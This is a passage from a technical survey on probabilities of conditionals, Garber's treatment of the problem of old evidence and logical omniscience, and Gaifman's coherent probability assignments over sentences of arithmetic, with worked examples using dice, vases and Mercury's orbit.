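P(A → B) = P(A and B) × (1 + P(not A) + P(not A)² + …) = P(A and B) / (1 − P(not A)) = P(A and B) / P(A),

which is P(B|A). For "if even, then six" the sum is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … = 1/3. For "if at most five, then one" it is 1/6 + 1/36 + 1/216 + … = 1/5, the value that no event in the original space could have. Some sequences never reach A, but together they have probability 0, so it doesn't matter whether the conditional counts as true or false there.

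The die example shows where Lewis's proof fails. If the first roll is a six, the conditional is true, as Lewis said. If the first roll is not a six, it is odd with probability 3/5, in which case later rolls decide the conditional and make it true with probability 1/3. It is two or four with probability 2/5, and the conditional is then false. So the probability of the conditional given "not six" is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5, but Lewis's proof requires it to be 0. The weighted average of the two cases is 1 × 1/6 + 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/3, as it should be.

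The 1/5 arises because conditioning on "not six" removes sixes only from the first roll, while the later rolls still come from an ordinary die. This preserves the equation, but it also makes the construction awkward. Someone who hears that the roll wasn't a six should now give "if it's even, it's a six" a probability of 0. To get that answer, they have to discard the old sequences and build new ones from a die that can't show six.

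### Statements nobody can be certain of

Van Fraassen (2024), in *Probabilities of Conditionals*, argues that Lewis had no good reason to expect the equation to still hold after conditioning. In the space of sequences, the statement "the die shows neither two nor six, and it is not the case that if it shows two or six, it shows six" has probability 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3. But someone whose probabilities satisfy the equation cannot be certain of this statement, because certainty would give "two or six" a probability of 0 and leave the conditional probability undefined.

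Van Fraassen compares this to the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It is snowing and I do not believe that it is snowing", which can be true although nobody could rationally believe them. A similar puzzle arises without conditionals. "The die won't show six, but its chance of showing six isn't zero" has a probability of 5/6 when the die is known to be fair. Someone certain of this sentence would be sure both that six won't come up and that it has some chance of coming up. He concludes that conditioning breaks down wherever people assign probabilities to statements about probabilities, not only for conditionals.

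This is a reasonable answer for statements like Moore's. It is less satisfactory for "the die doesn't show six", which people can learn without paradox and which is enough to make the two sides of the equation differ in the space of sequences.

Lewis had also asked how people could disagree about a conditional if its meaning shifted with their beliefs. Van Fraassen replies with an example. Peter tells Paul that Paul would die if he jumped, and Paul says he wouldn't, because he would never jump without a safety net. They would differ in the same way about the conditional probability, so van Fraassen sees no special difficulty about the conditional.

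The change also affects what it means for one statement to imply another. Normally, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. An exception is the inference from "the die shows an odd number or a six" to "if it doesn't show an odd number, it shows a six". Anyone certain of the premise must be certain of the conclusion, but the premise has probability 2/3 and the conclusion 1/3. Van Fraassen shows that the two tests for implication, preserving certainty and never lowering probability, agree if every admissible probability function can be conditioned. They don't agree when the equation holds, as in the die example.

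### Orders instead of endless sequences

Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2020), in *Boolean algebras of conditionals, probability and logic*, found a finite space that can replace the infinite sequences for simple conditionals about something finite, such as a die with six faces. They started from a few rules for combining conditionals. For example, "a given a" is always true, and conditionals with the same "if" part combine like ordinary events. They also required that if a ⊆ b ⊆ c, then "a given b" and "b given c" together amount to "a given c".

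They then proved that the outcomes of the resulting space correspond to the possible orders of the original outcomes. The conditional "if A, then B" is true in an order when the first member of A in that order also belongs to B. The probability of an order is the probability of drawing the outcomes in that order without replacement. We can simplify the die to three outcomes: six (probability 1/6), two or four (1/3) and odd (1/2).

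| Order | Probability | "If even, then six" |
|---|---|---|
| six, two or four, odd | 1/6 × 2/5 = 4/60 | true |
| six, odd, two or four | 1/6 × 3/5 = 6/60 | true |
| two or four, six, odd | 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/60 | false |
| two or four, odd, six | 1/3 × 3/4 = 15/60 | false |
| odd, six, two or four | 1/2 × 1/3 = 10/60 | true |
| odd, two or four, six | 1/2 × 2/3 = 20/60 | false |

The true rows add up to 20/60, or 1/3. These six orders form 64 events, of which 14 are simple conditionals and the other 50 combine these. If all six faces are kept separate, there are 720 equally likely orders, and six comes before both two and four in 240 of them. In general, n outcomes have n! orders.

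Most ways of assigning probabilities to the orders don't work. Suppose the two orders that begin with six get 0 and the other four get 1/4 each. Then "six" has probability 0, "even" has 1/2 and "if even, then six" has 1/4. But the probability of "six" should be the product of the last two, 1/8. Drawing without replacement avoids this mismatch because it makes "even" and "if even, then six" independent.

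Flaminio and colleagues point out that the equation doesn't always determine the probabilities of the orders. They say this happens with three or more outcomes, but it takes at least four, because with three the conditional probabilities fix all six figures in the table. With a four-sided die, we can make the orders 1234 and 2143 slightly more likely and the orders 1243 and 2134 less likely by the same amount. Every simple conditional keeps its probability, but "if one or two, then one" and "if three or four, then three" are now true together more often. So the probability the space gives to a combination of conditionals depends partly on the assumption of independence, not only on P(B|A).

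### Conditionals with no truth value

Decades before Lewis's proof, de Finetti had proposed a different account, which treats "B given A" as a bet. The bettor wins if A and B both happen and loses if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, the bet is off and the bettor gets the money back. The conditional is true if the bettor wins, false if the bettor loses, and neither true nor false if the bet is off. Daniel Rothschild has developed a version of this account more recently, as have Paul Égré, Lorenzo Rossi and Jan Sprenger in joint work.

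If a conditional is neither true nor false when its antecedent is false, its probability is the chance that it is true given that it is either true or false. On a roll of a fair die, "if even, then six" is true on one face, false on two and neither on the three odd faces. Its probability is therefore 1/3, which can be calculated without a larger space.

Here Lewis's proof goes wrong in the averaging. The conditional has probability 1 given six and 0 given not six, as he required. But the weights 1/6 and 5/6 include the odd rolls, on which the conditional has no truth value. Among the even rolls, a six has probability 1/3 and anything else 2/3, so the correct average is 1/3.

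Joining conditionals with "and" causes difficulty. Consider "if the die is even, it shows six, and if it's odd, it shows five". One of the two conditionals always lacks a truth value. Under de Finetti's rule, "and" takes the lower of the two values, with "neither" ranked between false and true. The sentence can be false but never true, so its probability is 0. Another rule ignores the conditional that has no value, so the sentence is true on five and six and has probability 1/3. The space of sequences gives 1/9, the product of 1/3 and 1/3, which seems best for someone who sees no connection between the two conditionals.

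On Adams's approach, an inference is valid, roughly, if its conclusion can't be unlikely while all its premises are likely. The trouble here reflects a general result that Vann McGee proved in 1981: adding truth values beyond true and false can't reproduce this notion of validity as long as the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results* (Mura, 2021) keeps de Finetti's idea but adds possible worlds, so that the value of a compound can depend on more than the values of its parts. The revised theory agrees with Adams's logic and extends it to compounds of conditionals.

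We can record a conditional as the value of de Finetti's bet on it, which is 1 if the bettor wins, 0 if the bettor loses, and the price of the bet if it is off. For "if even, then six" the average is 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. *Compound conditionals as random quantities and Boolean algebras* (2022) extends this treatment to compound conditionals and proves that the resulting quantities have the same algebraic structure as the events in the finite space of orders. So a conditional can have a gap in de Finetti's sense and still obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", provided that something more than one roll of the die fills the gap.

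### Conditionals inside conditionals

The finite space of Flaminio and colleagues doesn't allow one conditional inside another. The space of sequences does. To evaluate (A → B) → C, we drop draws from the front of the sequence until what remains makes A → B true, then check whether C holds at the first remaining draw. If A, B and C contain no conditionals themselves, the probability is

P(C | A and B) × P(A) + P(C and not A).

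This formula sometimes gives results that people find wrong. The philosopher Andrew Bacon gives an example with ten vases, of which seven are fragile and will break if dropped, and three are shatter-proof. Two of the fragile ones are priceless, and an earthquake may have knocked some vases off their shelves. The natural answer for the probability of "if vase eight broke if it was dropped, it is priceless" is 2/7, or about 0.29, because seven vases would break if dropped and two of those are priceless. If the vase has a 1/2 chance of having fallen, independently of its price, the formula gives 2/7 × 1/2 + 2/10 × 1/2, or about 0.24.

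The figure is too low because a sequence may start with a shatter-proof vase still on its shelf. Under the rule, we draw again to determine whether it would have broken, and the vase may be fragile in the new draw. So "It broke if it was dropped" can be true of a vase that can't break. Kaufmann proposes drawing again only among possibilities that agree with the first draw on facts that don't causally depend on the antecedent, such as whether the vase is fragile. This gives 2/7.

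The repair depends on causal knowledge that the probabilities don't contain, and it can violate the equation it was meant to preserve. Suppose the owner keeps fragile vases on safer shelves, so that only half of the vases that fall are fragile. The probability that vase eight broke given that it fell is then 1/2. But Kaufmann's rule gives "if it was dropped, it broke" a probability of 7/10, the chance that the vase is fragile.

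In Justin Khoo's example, a poker player named Paul has a 0.25 chance of holding the weaker hand and a 0.2 chance of winning if he does. The chance that he cheated is 0.95 if he holds the weaker hand and wins, and 0.2 if he doesn't hold the weaker hand. Khoo judges "if Paul won if he had the weaker hand, he cheated" very likely, but the formula gives it a probability of 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.39.

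Kaufmann defends the low figure. He argues that Paul probably has the better hand, and that learning how Paul would have done with the weaker one gives no information about whether he cheated with the better one. Kaufmann thinks Khoo is silently adding "if he had the weaker hand" to the end of the sentence, and the expanded sentence has a probability of 0.95. This explanation of the intuition is believable, though Kaufmann calls it speculative. It also makes the theory harder to test, because any mismatch can be explained by saying that the listener understood a different sentence.

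In 2019 Randall McCutcheon considered a purely mathematical failure, which is harder to explain away, involving the sentence ((C → A) → C) → A. In the space of sequences, whenever the antecedent is false at the start and becomes true at a later draw, A is true at that later draw, so the whole sentence is true. This gives the sentence too high a probability. Suppose each draw is a toss of two fair coins, with C for heads on one and A for heads on the other. The equation requires a probability of 5/8, but the space of sequences gives 13/16.

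Few people would say McCutcheon's sentence. Kaufmann's closest English example has three conditionals and is hard to follow: a material won't be used if it's unsuitable if it breaks if someone puts it under stress. Still, van Fraassen had proved the equation for this space only with a single conditional nested on one side, and he expected it to fail beyond that. Another theorem in his 1976 paper covers conditionals of any depth, but the logic it supports is weaker than Stalnaker's.

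Bacon answers with sequences of sequences, then sequences of those, and so on. For a conditional whose antecedent contains another conditional, the search takes place at a higher level, so the draws that settle the inner conditional don't interfere with the outer one. The equation then holds at every finite depth of nesting, and McCutcheon's sentence has probability 5/8. The vase example still needs Kaufmann's repair, because it has the same probability in Bacon's space as in the simpler one.

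### One draw from A and all of A

None of these theories gives the probability that A implies B. Suppose a raffle has a hundred red tickets and exactly one of them wins. "If the ticket is red, it loses" has a probability of 0.99 in any of these theories, but the red tickets are certainly not contained in the losing ones. The 0.99 is the chance that a single ticket drawn from A, the red tickets, is in B, the losing tickets, whereas A implies B only if every ticket in A is in B.

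The event that every red ticket in the sequence loses looks more like containment. The chance that the first hundred red tickets drawn all lose is about 0.37, and for the first thousand it is about 0.00004. For the whole sequence it is 0. In general, the chance is 0 whenever P(B|A) is below 1 and 1 when P(B|A) equals 1, so the event can't represent an uncertain containment. It can even have probability 1 when containment fails, as with the die loaded never to show two or four.

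The conditionals don't chain like containments either. In the sequence 2, 6, …, "if six, then even" and "if even, then at most four" are true, but "if six, then at most four" is false. So the conditionals that are true in a sequence need not form a possible pattern of containments.

The difference is clearest when containment is uncertain. Suppose again that A means "even" and a hidden coin toss has decided whether B means "six" or "at least two". An even roll lies in B with probability 1/3 on one meaning and 1 on the other, so P(B|A) is 2/3, while the chance that A ⊆ B is 1/2. If we add the coin to the original space and draw sequences from it, we get 2/3, because each draw includes a new toss. To get 1/2, we have to toss the coin once and keep the result while we check all three even faces.

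## Entailments as new events: Garber's proposal of 1983 and its successors

A more direct way to represent uncertainty about whether one statement implies another is to give the implication its own letter and assign that letter a probability. The philosopher Daniel Garber did this in his 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* to solve a problem about scientific evidence.

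### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier recognized that Newtonian mechanics could not account for all of the shift. In 1915 Albert Einstein worked out that his new theory, general relativity, implied the observed shift, and this made him and others more confident in the theory.

Let H be general relativity and E the statement that Mercury's orbit shifts as observed. On the usual probabilistic account, E supports H if P(H|E) is higher than P(H). The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this gives the wrong answer for Mercury. Astronomers had been sure of E for half a century, so P(E) was 1. P(H and E) then equals P(H), and so does P(H|E). Copernicus argued from observations collected over many centuries and Newton from laws that Kepler had already established, so the same calculation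 would leave their theories without support too. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Garber held that what Einstein learned in 1915 was that H implies E, not E itself. The standard theory cannot represent this discovery because it assumes logical omniscience. Garber thought it absurd to demand omniscience about logic but not about observable facts. He argued that someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

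Pettigrew's rule for learning an implication doesn't help here, because it removes the case in which H is true and E is false, and anyone certain of E already gives that case probability 0. Garber made the same objection to Good's evolving probabilities. Garber needed a statement that Einstein could doubt while being certain of E.

### A letter for the entailment

Let X be the entailment statement H ⊢ E. Garber treats X, H and E as atomic, meaning that the probabilities ignore their inner structure. A scientist weighing general relativity against one observation doesn't have to build all of the theory's structure into the probabilities. Garber compares this to using a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time, instead of building a robot that can handle every sentence of science.

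The possible cases are then the eight ways of making H, E and X true or false. X is either a logical truth or not, but the calculator allows for both. A person who gives X a probability of 0.3 can't lose money in all eight cases, so the credence is coherent relative to these cases.

So far X could mean anything. To connect it with implication, Garber requires that

P(H and X and not E) = 0.

This is a probabilistic version of modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer E from H and "H implies E". It has sensible consequences. Someone who is certain that H implies E and that E is false must be certain that H is false, and someone who learns that H implies two contradictory things must reject H.

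Suppose a scientist is certain of E and gives H a probability of 0.2. The scientist gives the proposition "H implies E" a probability of 0.7 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. These figures determine the probabilities of all eight combinations of truth values for H, E and "H implies E".

| H | E | X | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| true | true | false | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
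| true | false | true | 0, by modus ponens and because E is certain |
| true | false | false | 0, because E is certain |
| false | true | true | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| false | true | false | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| false | false | true | 0, because E is certain |
| false | false | false | 0, because E is certain |

X has a total probability of 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30. When the scientist learns X, the probability of H becomes 0.14/0.30, or about 0.47. Learning X more than doubles the probability of H, although E was certain throughout.

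The increase comes entirely from giving X a probability of 0.7 given H and 0.2 given not H. If we swap these two figures, learning X lowers the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07. If they are equal, it stays at 0.2. As Garber says in a note, X supports H exactly when P(X|H) is higher than P(X|not H). The modus ponens condition makes no difference, because the cell it sets to zero was already zero.

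### What Garber proved

Garber's general construction starts with infinitely many atomic statements and their combinations by "and", "or" and "not". For every pair A and B of these statements, it adds a new atomic statement A ⊢ B. Entailments can't appear inside other entailments. Garber proved that at least one probability function satisfies the modus ponens condition for every pair and gives every entailment statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction, where modus ponens forces the probability to be 0.

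The proof shows that the condition is weak. It begins with a probability function that gives 0 only to contradictions. Unless H is a tautology or a contradiction, we can give H ⊢ E the same probabilities as "not H", both alone and in combination with other statements. H and H ⊢ E are then never true together, so no case can violate modus ponens. But if P(H) is 0.2, then P(H ⊢ E) is 0.8 and P(H | H ⊢ E) is 0. A scientist with these credences who learned that general relativity implies Mercury's orbit would have to abandon the theory.

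This function can't represent Einstein anyway, because it makes nobody certain of an ordinary fact like E. Garber therefore proved a separate theorem for old evidence. Choose any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for H and X, say s and r. If H and X were independent, "H and X" would have probability rs. Garber adds a small amount ε to that cell and to the cell where both are false, and subtracts ε from the two cells where only one is true. This leaves P(H) and P(X) as they were, but P(H|X) becomes

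(rs + ε)/r = s + ε/r,

which is higher than s. The table above has r = 0.3, s = 0.2 and ε = 0.08. In Garber's own example r and s are both 0.4 and ε is 0.14, so H rises to 0.75. A negative ε makes H fall. So infinitely many probability functions let the discovery support the theory, and infinitely many others let it count against the theory.

Glymour accepted that scientists are responding to the discovery of a logical connection, but he thought its effect on probabilities was the least interesting thing about it. Garber replied that we need some way to compare connections. With the right auxiliary assumption, for example, anybody can make data from a sociological study fit an equation in physics, and no physicist would be impressed. This is a fair point, but Garber's probabilities only record the physicist's lack of interest without explaining it.

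### When should the discovery help?

Discovering an implication doesn't always support a theory. Richard Jeffrey imagined a theory of acupuncture that implied the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. Discovering this implication would make the theory less credible, because the most likely explanation is that the theory contradicts itself and so implies everything. Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), objects that Garber shows only that P(H|X) can be higher than P(H), and gives no reason why it should be higher for Einstein.

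Garber's contemporaries and successors tried to supply one. Ilkka Niiniluoto also argued in 1983 that learning an implication can support a theory, though Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, finds his treatment less rigorous than Garber's. Jeffrey, in the same year, offered actual conditions. Let Y be the statement that H implies not E. Jeffrey assumes that X and Y can't both be true and that each has some probability. His main condition is

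P(H | X or Y) ≥ P(H).

In words, learning that H settles whether E is true, without learning which way, would not make H less likely. By modus ponens, H and Y together would make E false. Since E is certain, Y rules out H. Given "X or Y", H can therefore be true only if X is, so H must be more probable given X alone than given "X or Y".

Jeffrey had in mind Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation would have consequences for the tides before he knew what they were. Sprenger objects that this conviction gave Newton a reason to work on the theory, but not to believe it. A theory that makes more predictions also has more ways to be wrong. Eells, like the philosopher John Earman, adds a numerical difficulty. If the scientist thinks X and Y equally likely, P(H | X or Y) is half of P(H|X), so it can't be more than 0.5. A theory that already has a probability of 0.6 could then never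 satisfy Jeffrey's condition.

Earman suggested a different condition in 1992: H should be more probable if it implies E than if it implies neither E nor not E. This is also enough for the conclusion. If H does not imply E, then either it implies neither E nor not E, or it implies not E, which reduces its probability to 0. But Sprenger thinks the condition assumes something very close to the conclusion.

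We can test both conditions on the eight-cell table by splitting the 0.64 probability that H and X are both false according to whether Y is true. Learning X raises the probability of H from 0.20 to 0.47 in every row below.

| P(Y) | Jeffrey: P(H given X or Y) must be at least 0.20 | Earman: P(H given neither) must be below 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23, met | 0.15, met |
| 0.5 | 0.18, not met | 0.30, met |
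| 0.6 | 0.16, not met | 0.60, not met |

So the discovery can support H even when both conditions fail. Eells describes someone like the scientist in the second row, who suspects that Einstein's equations imply something precise about Mercury but expects the implication to be false. This person would find a match all the more striking. Eells concludes that no general condition will identify the cases in which the discovery supports H, because they depend on the theory's subject and the scientist's other beliefs.

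In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "implies" with "adequately explains" and added a rival theory. For Mercury, the rival could be Newtonian mechanics with an unseen planet near the Sun. They assume that H is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the rival does or neither does. They also assume that H is more probable if both explain E than if only the rival does, and at least as probable if both do as if neither does. H is then at least as probable in each case where it explains E as in each case where it doesn't, and averaging over the cases shows that learning that H explains E raises the probability of H.

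Most of these assumptions are hard to dispute, but the comparison between "both" and "neither" isn't obvious. If an unseen planet had explained Mercury's orbit as well as relativity did, physicists would have had less reason to give up Newton's theory. They might then have found relativity less probable than if both explanations had failed.

Sprenger's own conditions use the credences of an imagined scientist who doesn't know E. We can write these as P*.

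- If H is true and implies E, E is certain.
- If H is false, E has the same positive probability whether or not H would have implied it.
- The odds on X given H, divided by the odds on X given not H, are higher than P*(E | H and not X).

Suppose this scientist gives H a probability of 0.2 and X a probability of 0.5, and considers them independent. E is certain if H and X are both true and has probability 0.25 otherwise. The ratio in the last condition is 1, which is higher than 0.25. Learning E alone would raise the probability of H to 0.125/0.325, or about 0.38. Learning both E and X would raise it to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. X alone does not change the probability of H, but it raises it once the scientist takes E into account, because X means that H predicts a fact that would otherwise be surprising.

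This comes closer than the other proposals to explaining why Mercury mattered. Still, a short calculation shows that when the other two conditions hold, the condition on the odds is equivalent to the conclusion. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, notes that as E becomes certain, this condition also becomes Garber's inequality, the requirement that X be more likely if H is true than if it is false.

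Pregel's main objection is that Sprenger has solved a different problem, since Einstein already knew E in 1915. One could reply by updating the imagined credences on E and treating the result as Einstein's actual credences. In the example, Einstein would then have raised his credence in H from 0.38 to 0.5 on discovering X. Pregel rejects this reply because X can't change the probability of H for the real Einstein. But the equation he uses applies to someone who is already certain of X, and Garber's construction is for people who aren't. So the reply seems to work, provided that the imagined credences exist.

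That is a large proviso, because Mercury's orbit had been part of astronomy for decades and had led astronomers to make other observations. If we remove E, we also have to decide what to do with everything they learned from them. Going back to 1859 doesn't help, because Einstein's other beliefs were very different from those of astronomers then. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, doubts that we could say what physicists would have thought of relativity if nobody had noticed the shift. Eells mentions a more extreme case, in which knowing E once saved the scientist's life.

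In *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but calls the 2015 proposals "either unsound or under-motivated". He objects to the claim that they cover theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it.

### Does X mean "implies"?

Van Fraassen objects that obeying modus ponens is not enough to make X mean "H implies E". The statement "H and E" obeys it too, as Garber acknowledged in a note. If X means "H and E" and E is certain, learning X amounts to learning that H is true, so the probability of H goes up.

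The difficulty is worse for old evidence, because when P(E) is 1, "H and X and not E" has probability 0 whatever X means. The eight-cell table would be the same if X meant "a physicist whom Einstein trusts likes the theory". Van Fraassen imagines a stubborn defender of the standard theory who insists that Einstein must have learned some statement and labels it "H ⊢ E". This defender could prove Garber's theorems just as easily.

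Garber also allowed X to stand for looser relations, such as "E is an instance of H". But this reading doesn't always obey modus ponens. Van Fraassen's example is the gas law PV = rT. A pressure of 2, a volume of 4 and a temperature of 8/r together make an instance of the law, but the law implies only that a gas with that pressure and volume has that temperature, not that any gas has these values. General relativity likewise implies Mercury's shift only when combined with facts about the Sun and Mercury's orbit, so H must include these facts for X to be a strict implication.

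One response is to require more of X. Without further conditions, someone can assign a probability of 0.9 to each of A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C, but only 0.1 to A ⊢ C. If A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C must together guarantee A ⊢ C, then A ⊢ C must be at least as probable as both of them holding, which here is at least 0.8. Garber lists this and several other possible requirements, and warns that each takes away some of the freedom to be uncertain.

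One item on his list is wrong for entailment. It gives "A implies B or C" the same probability as "A implies B, or A implies C", but "the die shows two or four" implies "it shows two, or it shows four" without implying either one alone. Combined with the rule that tautological implications have probability 1, this item would make people certain that every hypothesis implies either E or not E.

Van Fraassen considers a more basic requirement, based on the rule in logic that if we can derive E after assuming H, we may conclude that H implies E. In his probabilistic version, we look at all the credences a person could reach from their present ones by learning. If E is certain in every case where H is certain, whatever else the person has learned, then X, the event that H implies E, must have probability 1.

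This has a bad result when E is old evidence. A person who is certain of E and updates in the ordinary way stays certain of E, whatever they learn later. So every hypothesis meets the requirement, and someone who knows about Mercury's orbit has to be certain that general relativity implies it, that the theory of evolution implies it, and so on. Van Fraassen proves that X would always have the same probability as the material conditional "not H, or E". That is worse than omniscience, because people would be certain of false implications as well as true ones.

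Garber had already rejected a similar rule for the same reason. Avoiding the result would require asking whether H guarantees E in situations where the person doesn't know E, which brings back the imagined credences that caused trouble for Sprenger. The proof doesn't rule out more modest requirements, such as the one about chaining, but it means that X can't get its meaning from a general rule about proof that refers only to what a person could come to believe, starting from their current beliefs.

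### Truth tables still have to be right

Garber's scientist can doubt that H implies E but must still be certain of every tautology in the enlarged language. Eells finds it odd to require certainty about tautologies but not about other logical truths. The scientist must give probability 1 to a tautology too long for anyone to recognize, but may give any probability to the obvious "Everything that is F is F", because a truth table represents it by a single letter.

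Garber also noticed that if A implies B by truth tables alone, the scientist has to be certain of "not A, or B" but may doubt A ⊢ B. He defends this by arguing that a person can know that a statement is true without knowing that it's a logical truth. If this seems too strange, he says, we can add a rule that gives such entailments probability 1. Little would be lost, because the implications that matter in science usually depend on more than truth tables.

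Eells gives a harder case, in which H and E are complicated truth-functional statements that Garber's construction turns into single letters, while A and B have the same structure written out in full. The scientist must be certain of "not A, or B" but can be unsure whether H implies E, although the reasoning is identical. If the scientist can follow the reasoning for A and B, it's hard to see why they would miss it for H and E.

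This objection isn't very damaging for a single problem like Mercury, where three letters give a truth table of eight rows, which most people can manage. It matters much more for Garber's general theorem, whose language is infinite. Eells thinks Hacking's standard has the opposite problem, because it excuses a person for overlooking any implication. He would prefer a line that depends on how complex an inference is, but he leaves the measure of complexity for others to develop. Gaifman's limited stock of inferences is one way to draw such a line, although someone still has to choose the stock.

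### People who knew the implication all along

Garber's solution works for someone who has H and E first and discovers X later. But a scientist who designs a theory to account for a known fact knows X from the start. Garber and Eells say that E then does not raise the theory's probability, because the scientist took E into account when first assigning that probability. According to Eells, the theory may still deserve credit for being simple or for explaining E, but not for E itself.

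That is reasonable for a formula somebody has adjusted to fit the data. It is less convincing for a student who learns in a single lecture what general relativity says and that it implies Mercury's orbit. The student had no credence in H before learning X, so learning X could not have raised it. Yet Mercury's orbit seems just as good evidence for the student as it was for Einstein.

Physicists today are in a similar position, since they have been certain of both E and X for a long time. Eells says that a fact is part of a person's evidence for H if learning it raised the probability of H at some point in the past. Whether a fact meets this condition can depend on the order in which the person learned the facts. In his example the probability of H is 0.5 at first, and would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. Learning E raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 if E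 comes first, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 if F comes first. Brian Skyrms suggested comparing the probability of H given all the evidence with its probability given everything except E. By that test E counts against H in either order.

In neither version is Mercury's orbit itself quite evidence for relativity. Sprenger points out that, on Garber's account, Einstein became more confident because he learned that relativity implies the orbit, so the evidence is that implication.

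In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Colin Howson argues that no approach of Garber's kind can solve the problem, and that the standard theory already has a solution. He had earlier suggested removing E from what a person knows and asking how much their odds on H would change if they learned it now. This is easy to do for a coin. Suppose somebody sees five heads in a row and only then wonders whether the coin has two heads. The five heads have probability 1 if it does and 1/32 if it is fair, so they favour the two-headed coin by 32 to 1, even though they have already been seen. It makes no difference when anyone noticed that a two-headed coin always lands heads. For Mercury, however, Howson's suggestion requires the same imagined credences as Sprenger's.

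Some recent proposals change the account in other ways. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, argue that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it's the only way to account for what they already know. Finding that there is no unseen planet near the Sun could then support relativity even for someone who had known X all along. *Fragmentation and old evidence* (2021) starts from the idea that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments rather than forming a single system. A physicist might then be certain of Mercury's orbit in one fragment and uncertain of it in another.

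## Probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic, from Gaifman to logical induction

Garber gave each entailment its own letter because his atomic statements had no inner structure. In the language of arithmetic, an entailment is already a sentence. Kurt Gödel introduced a way to number all sentences and proofs in 1931, which turns "there is a proof of B from A" into a claim that a whole number with a certain property exists. Levine (2026) explains how this coding lets arithmetic express facts about its own proofs in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. Anyone who assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic therefore also assigns one to every entailment among those sentences. The assignment also covers sentences about digits of pi and the outputs of computer programs.

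The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and "less than", as well as "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". Its standard axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, and a theorem here is a sentence that follows from them. Gödel proved that if the axioms are consistent, some sentences are undecidable: neither the sentence nor its negation is a theorem. If the axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, as nearly all mathematicians believe, one undecidable sentence is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", expressed in arithmetic as the claim that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms.

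### Coherence as a mixture of complete theories

In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities of all these sentences to be coherent. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state the definition as two conditions:

- Every theorem has probability 1.
- If it is a theorem that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

These are the familiar rules with "theorem" in place of "tautology". They imply that if φ provably implies ψ, then P(φ) is at most P(ψ), by the same subtraction as in the California example.

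Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences corresponds to a distribution over complete consistent theories. Such a theory contains all the theorems, contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ, and never contradicts itself. It is like a row in an infinite truth table. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it, much as de Finetti's coherent credences are weighted averages of truth values.

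To recover the weights from the probabilities, we can list all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … If P(φ₁) is 0.7 and P(φ₁ and φ₂) is 0.5, the theories that contain both sentences get a weight of 0.5, and those that contain φ₁ but not φ₂ get 0.2. Each further sentence splits these groups again. This works as long as no weight ends up on an infinite series of choices that no consistent theory could make. The compactness theorem of logic guarantees this, because if infinitely many sentences are inconsistent together, some finite number of them already are, and that finite combination has probability 0.

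Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel prove the correspondence this way in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), using models in place of theories. A model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms are true, and the sentences true in a model form a complete, consistent theory.

### Gaifman's condition

These two conditions still allow strange probabilities for "for all" sentences. Let ψ(n) be "the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction". We can check this for any particular n by decoding the number, so ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are theorems and have probability 1. But "for all n, ψ(n)" is the undecidable sentence about consistency, and a coherent assignment can give it 0.7. The other 0.3 goes to theories that contain "some number codes a proof of a contradiction" along with ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. These theories are consistent, and their models contain extra, "nonstandard"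 numbers larger than all the ordinary ones.

Gaifman proposed a further condition that excludes these cases, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in 1966:

P(for all x, ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

This condition is natural if the things we are talking about form a list. If every swan is on the list, "all swans are white" means only that swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from the other two if we count only models that contain exactly the things on the list.

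In arithmetic, however, the condition leaves no uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment satisfying it gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the natural numbers and 0 to every sentence that is false. A sentence we can settle by a finite calculation already has probability 1 or 0, because either it or its negation is a theorem. For a sentence "for all x, ψ(x)", where each ψ(n) can be settled this way, there are two cases. If every ψ(n) is true, all the finite conjunctions have probability 1, and so does the "for all" sentence. If some ψ(k) is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0, and so does the "for all" sentence. The same argument works for "there is", and repeating it covers sentences with any number of these quantifiers.

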